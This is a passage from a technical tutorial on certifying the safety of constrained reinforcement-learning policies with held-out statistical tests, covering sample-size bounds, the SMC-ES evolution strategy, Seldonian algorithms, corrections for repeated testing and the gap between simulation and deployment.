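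If a finished front has 100 policies and errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20, estimating all the mean costs simultaneously to within 5 units takes about 194 new episodes per policy, or 19,400 in total. A single policy fixed in advance would need 62. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) reduces this overhead by splitting the data. It uses one part to find the front and order its members, then tests them in that order on the other part, stopping at the first failure.

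## Testing the chosen policy on fresh episodes

Each of the techniques described so far can return a policy that only looks feasible. A held-out test after the search can catch such a policy. The user freezes the chosen policy, runs it on new episodes, and accepts it only if their costs are low enough.

Once the search has stopped, the policy's weights are fixed. The costs of its new episodes are independent draws from its own cost distribution, so they are unaffected by the luck that helped it get selected. A statistical bound that holds for any fixed policy therefore holds for this one, whether the search used a penalty, stochastic ranking or any other method. If an over-budget policy passes the test with probability at most δ for every possible outcome of the search, the same limit holds on average over all searches.

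The limit δ applies to the probability that a search and its test end with an over-budget policy being accepted. It doesn't limit the share of accepted policies that are over budget. Suppose δ = 0.01 and 990 of 1,000 searches end with an over-budget policy. About ten of those policies could pass the test, and so could the ten feasible ones, so half of the accepted policies might be over budget. An accepted policy is more trustworthy if the search finds feasible policies more often.

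### How many episodes it takes to certify a mean

If no episode can cost more than C_max, Hoeffding's inequality states that, with confidence 1 − δ,

J_C ≤ Ĉ + C_max·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where Ĉ is the average cost of n new episodes. The policy passes if the right-hand side is at most d. The added margin equals the gap between the policy's true mean and the budget when n = C_max²·ln(1/δ)/(2·gap²).

The empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the measured variance, replaces the margin with

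√(2s²·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7C_max·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where s is the standard deviation of the n costs. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, credits this form to Maurer and Pontil. The range C_max now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n.

The table gives the number of episodes at which each margin equals the gap, for a budget of 25, C_max = 200, δ = 0.01 and s = 20. The last column uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average cost is normally distributed.

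| Policy | Gap | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20 | 230 | 170 | 9 |
| A | 5 | 3,700 | 880 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 92,000 | 8,500 | 2,170 |

With these numbers of episodes, each policy passes only about half the time, because passing requires an estimated cost no higher than its true mean. Under Hoeffding's bound, about 23% more episodes raise the chance of passing to 95%.

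Using a t-test on only a few episodes is risky when costs are skewed. A policy that costs 200 in 15% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean cost of 30, but there is a 23% chance that nine test episodes will all cost nothing. The policy would then pass, even though the test is meant to wrongly pass such a policy at most 1% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires more test episodes when C_max is larger. If an episode has 1,000 steps that can each add one unit of cost, C_max is 1,000, and the test needs 25 times as many episodes as it would with a C_max of 200. A designer could keep C_max at 200 by ending any episode whose cost reaches that level, provided the same rule applies in deployment.

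No number of episodes will reliably certify the optimal mixture of C and E, because its mean cost equals the budget of 25. A user who wants a certificate has to leave part of the budget unused. For example, a mixture with a mean cost of 20 has a return of 108 instead of 124, and certifying it under Hoeffding's bound takes as many episodes as certifying A.

### Certifying single episodes

A limit on single episodes needs no range or variance, since each episode either meets the specification or breaks it. If a policy breaks it with probability above ε, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is at most δ when

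n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = δ = 0.01, the result is 459 episodes. Tightening δ alone to 0.001 raises it only to 688, but tightening ε alone to 0.001 raises it to 4,603.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy that breaks the specification in 0.1% of episodes, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 37% chance of failing the test. If the user decides beforehand to allow one failure, the test needs 662 episodes for the same guarantee, and that policy's chance of failing drops to 14%.

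### An evolution strategy with a built-in test

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, combined an evolution strategy with statistical model checking, which uses random simulations to establish a property of a system at a stated confidence. Their certificate covers scenarios. A scenario consists of a starting state and all the disturbances that follow, so it fixes everything random about an episode. The algorithm works as follows:

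1. Choose a small set of varied scenarios.
2. Search for a policy that violates no constraint on this set and has the highest possible worst-case return γ.
3. Run that policy on new random scenarios and look for counterexamples, where it violates a constraint or returns less than γ.
4. If there are none, return the policy and γ. Otherwise add the counterexamples to the set and go back to step 2.

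In the implementation, step 3 lowers γ slightly to allow for small variations in return. The test comes from Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025), who used it in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* to design a controller for a system with 1,276 equations.

The search in step 2 finds the scenarios with the worst combinations of return and violation. It tests pairs of opposite perturbations of the current policy on these scenarios and scores the results with the augmented Lagrangian described earlier. The first search averages the scores over the scenarios. Later searches use the worst case and a smaller learning rate.

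Scenarios can be repeated exactly, so costs on the training set contain no noise, and squaring them doesn't introduce the bias that noise would cause. The remaining error comes from scenarios missing from the set, and counterexamples gradually fill those gaps. The multiplier λ may be more of a problem, because violations here can't be negative, so the usual update can raise λ but never lower it.

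### Results and computing cost

All the reported certificates use ε = δ = 0.01. Curcio and colleagues tested six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a speed limit, where any step over the limit counts as a violation. For each task, the table compares their certified return with the average results of the baseline with the lowest average cost.

| Task | SMC-ES, certified return | Lowest-cost baseline | Its cost | Its return |
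|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | PID Lagrangian | 0 | 6,621 |
| Ant | 3,016 | Lagrangian TRPO | 3.6 | 3,157 |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | RCPO | 3.7 | 3,072 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | CUP | 5.4 | 1,716 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,956 | Lagrangian PPO | 0 | 3,025 |
| Swimmer | 158 | PCPO | 17.3 | 60 |

The certified returns are at most 9% below the baselines' average returns, and on Swimmer they are more than twice as high. The comparison favours the baselines on return, because a certified return has to hold in nearly every episode, not just on average. But the baselines weren't designed to reach zero violations, so a positive cost doesn't mean they failed at their own task.

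On the standard MuJoCo tasks, the constraint is to avoid unsafe states such as a fall. SMC-ES certified a return of 12,240 on Humanoid, above the best baseline average of 11,888. On Ant it certified 6,505, while the best baseline averaged 10,133. Curcio and colleagues write that the Humanoid policy never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate allows a fall or a low return in up to 1% of scenarios.

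They also ran the safety part of the test on 25 published policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection, and only six passed. All four Humanoid policies failed. These policies came from training methods that reward staying upright but don't enforce it as a constraint, so the result provides little evidence about safe-learning algorithms. A failure also doesn't show that a policy breaks the specification in more than 1% of scenarios, because a policy that breaks it in only 0.2% would still fail a 459-episode test 60% of the time.

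To approximate the difference between simulation and reality, Curcio and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1% to sensors and actuators. SMC-ES still found a certified policy for every task. The certified return fell from 6,482 to 4,722 on Walker2d without a speed limit and from 158 to 94 on the speed-limited Swimmer, but it changed little on most of the other speed-limited tasks.

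The search needs far more computation than gradient-based learning. Humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, which Curcio and colleagues estimate would be about 10,900 hours on one core. The baselines took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Adding cores also brings diminishing returns. On the speed-limited HalfCheetah task, going from 128 to 1,024 cores, an eightfold increase, made the search only about four times faster, cutting the time from 4.05 hours to 1.02.

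The search must account for most of the episodes run. A test with 459 episodes uses only slightly more than the 400 in one generation of an evolution strategy that runs 100 candidates for four episodes each.

### Zero violations compared with an average budget

SMC-ES uses a chance constraint with a budget of zero, so an episode counts as a violation whether the policy exceeds the speed limit for one step or for 500. An average budget of 25 permits a policy to exceed the limit for one step in every episode, or for 500 steps in one episode out of 20.

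In a 1,000-step task where each violation costs one unit, the SMC-ES certificate also limits the mean. At most 1% of episodes can have any cost, so the mean is at most 10, within the usual budget of 25. But a mean within the budget doesn't guarantee the certificate. With a standard deviation of 20, E can pass a test of its mean with a few hundred episodes. It still exceeds 25 in 16% of episodes, so it has virtually no chance of staying under 25 for 459 episodes in a row.

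A user can make the specification less strict by counting an episode as a violation only if its total cost exceeds the budget d. The same test then certifies a chance constraint for that budget. An expected-cost constraint needs one of the bounds on the mean instead, because no single episode can show whether a policy meets it.

The SMC-ES experiments covered only locomotion. On navigation tasks, none of the policies Tetteh and Fleming tested kept its worst episodes within budget, so SMC-ES might never find a policy to certify there.

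### Testing candidates in turn

SMC-ES may test many candidate policies before one passes. Its correctness proof applies a theorem for a single test to the last test, although the loop ends there because that policy passed. A policy that breaks the specification slightly more often than allowed has almost a 1% chance of passing. Over 20 tests of such policies, the chance of at least one wrong pass can approach 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The stated confidence of 99% therefore doesn't follow without a correction for repeated testing.

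The danger comes almost entirely from policies close to the limit. A policy that breaks the specification in 2% of scenarios would pass a 459-episode test only about once in 10,600 attempts. After 20 uncorrected tests, the user could still claim with 99% confidence that the accepted policy breaks the specification in at most 1.64% of scenarios.

The published certificates may hold even with repeated testing. Curcio and colleagues report that passing requires well over 1,000 clean scenarios in a row. If every test required at least 1,000, each would have an error probability of about 0.00004, and the stated confidence would still hold after about 230 tests.

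An explicit correction for repeated testing requires relatively few extra episodes. A user who plans at most K tests can run each with an error limit of δ/K. For ε = δ = 0.01, this raises the number of clean episodes required per test from 459 to 757 for 20 tests and 917 for 100. If there is no maximum, test k can use the shrinking limit described earlier, 6δ/(π²k²), which requires 508 clean episodes in the first test and 1,104 in the twentieth.

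The same issue arises in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which improves a policy in stages by repeating a search and a test. The printed paper gives 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of at least one wrong acceptance over k rounds. Thomas (2017) corrects this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. He leaves open whether the slightly smaller bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ holds, because the rounds share training data. The smaller bound does hold if every test uses entirely new episodes, since each test then has an error probability of at most δ regardless of what happened before.

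Reusing test episodes weakens the guarantee, because they may have influenced which later candidate was selected. Thomas and his co-authors nevertheless recommended a version of their algorithm that keeps old test data, since the larger test sets let it accept better policies. Its measured error rate was below 0.6% in all three of their case studies, compared with a permitted 5%. The bounds were conservative enough to offset the bias in those studies, but this doesn't prove that they always will be.

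A user with a fixed list of candidates can test them all at once. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) splits the permitted error δ equally among all tests of all candidates, and the user may then choose any candidate that passes. The paper warns that adding candidates after seeing failed tests would need a new argument. *StepCOPS* (2026) uses Holm's method, which uses the permitted error more efficiently. It compares the strongest result among K candidates with δ/K, the next strongest with δ/(K − 1), and so on until one fails.

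If the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure, no correction for multiple tests is necessary. The user can accept an over-budget policy only if the first over-budget policy in the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. For example, a user could test E, then A, then B, and keep the last policy that passed. SMC-ES instead stops at the first pass, so every over-budget policy it tests has a chance of being accepted by mistake.

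### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), turned the held-out test into a general design for learning algorithms. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if

P[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns for data D, and g measures undesirable behaviour. For a cost budget, g is J_C − d. The probability refers to the random data, because a given policy is either within budget or not.

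A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data, using perhaps 20% to search for a single candidate and the other 80% to test it. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". An algorithm that uses an approximation such as the t-test is only "quasi-Seldonian".

The search also predicts whether each candidate would pass the coming test, which can change which policy it should choose. With C_max = 200 and δ = 0.01, a test of 1,000 episodes has a Hoeffding margin of 9.6, so the search should look for policies with a mean cost below 15.4. Of the five, only E qualifies. With 10,000 episodes, the margin falls to 3.0 and A becomes the better choice. In the t-test version, the search doubles the predicted margin, because underestimating it would often lead to "No Solution Found".

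The 2015 algorithm follows the same plan with CMA-ES as its search method. Its constraint is a minimum return rather than a maximum cost. It scores a candidate by its predicted return if the predicted lower bound on that return is high enough, and by the lower bound otherwise. This is close to a feasibility rule with a safety margin. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the version with the strictest bound safely improved the initial policy after 900 episodes.

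In 2019, Thomas and colleagues applied a quasi-Seldonian algorithm to insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Over 200 trials, it never chose a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the test often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this.

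Seldonian algorithms can test a new policy without running it by reweighting old episodes according to how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions. This is valuable when episodes involve patients or real machines, whereas SMC-ES has to run every candidate and needs a simulator. Reweighting works poorly for evolution strategies whose policies are deterministic networks with continuous actions. Such a network would almost never take exactly the same actions as an earlier policy, so nearly every old episode would get a weight of zero. The estimated cost would then be far too low, and an unsafe policy could pass.

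### When no policy passes

A failed test doesn't show that a policy is over budget, and the user may need a larger test. But continuing the same test until the policy passes would invalidate the bounds above, because they assume n is fixed in advance. A second test needs new episodes and its own share of δ. So does a test against a looser specification, if the user chooses that specification after seeing the first test fail.

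Thomas and colleagues recommend returning to an existing policy, such as a patient's current insulin doses, if there is one. One baseline in *SNPL* (2025) does this whenever any of its safety bounds fails. The guarantee for "No Solution Found" assumes that this outcome is safe. If the existing policy is over budget, returning to it keeps the formal guarantee for new policies but leaves the actual cost too high. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit applications that have no existing policy but still require a decision.

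An algorithm that always outputs "No Solution Found" also satisfies the definition. A fair comparison of certified search methods should therefore report how often each method outputs a policy, as well as that policy's return.

### When deployment differs from the simulator

A certificate holds for the distribution that the test episodes were drawn from. If deployment differs from the simulator by a total variation distance of 0.05, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points, a certified violation rate of 1% could rise to 6%. A certified mean cost of 25 could rise to 35 if no episode can cost more than 200. The user usually doesn't know this distance.

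Even a small change in conditions can matter if violations are concentrated in a few situations. A policy might fail only from one starting position that the simulator chooses 0.05% of the time. It would have about an 80% chance of passing a 459-episode test, but would fail every episode for an operator who always starts there. The certification of SMC-ES policies for noisy sensors covers only the kind and amount of noise in the simulator, and Curcio and colleagues leave transfer to real robots for future work.

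The measured cost may also miss some of the harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, trained language models under a pessimistic cost constraint and then used a Seldonian safety test. The costs came from a second model, trained on human judgements of which responses were more harmful. Their guarantee therefore applies to that model's average score, and a harmful response with a low score would count as safe.

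Testing on new episodes from the real system would remove the error due to the simulator, but not errors in the cost measure. At ε = δ = 0.01, this again takes 459 clean episodes, and any failure now has real consequences. For the result to keep holding, conditions also have to stay the same after the test, since worn joints or a new floor surface can change a robot's costs even if the policy stays the same.
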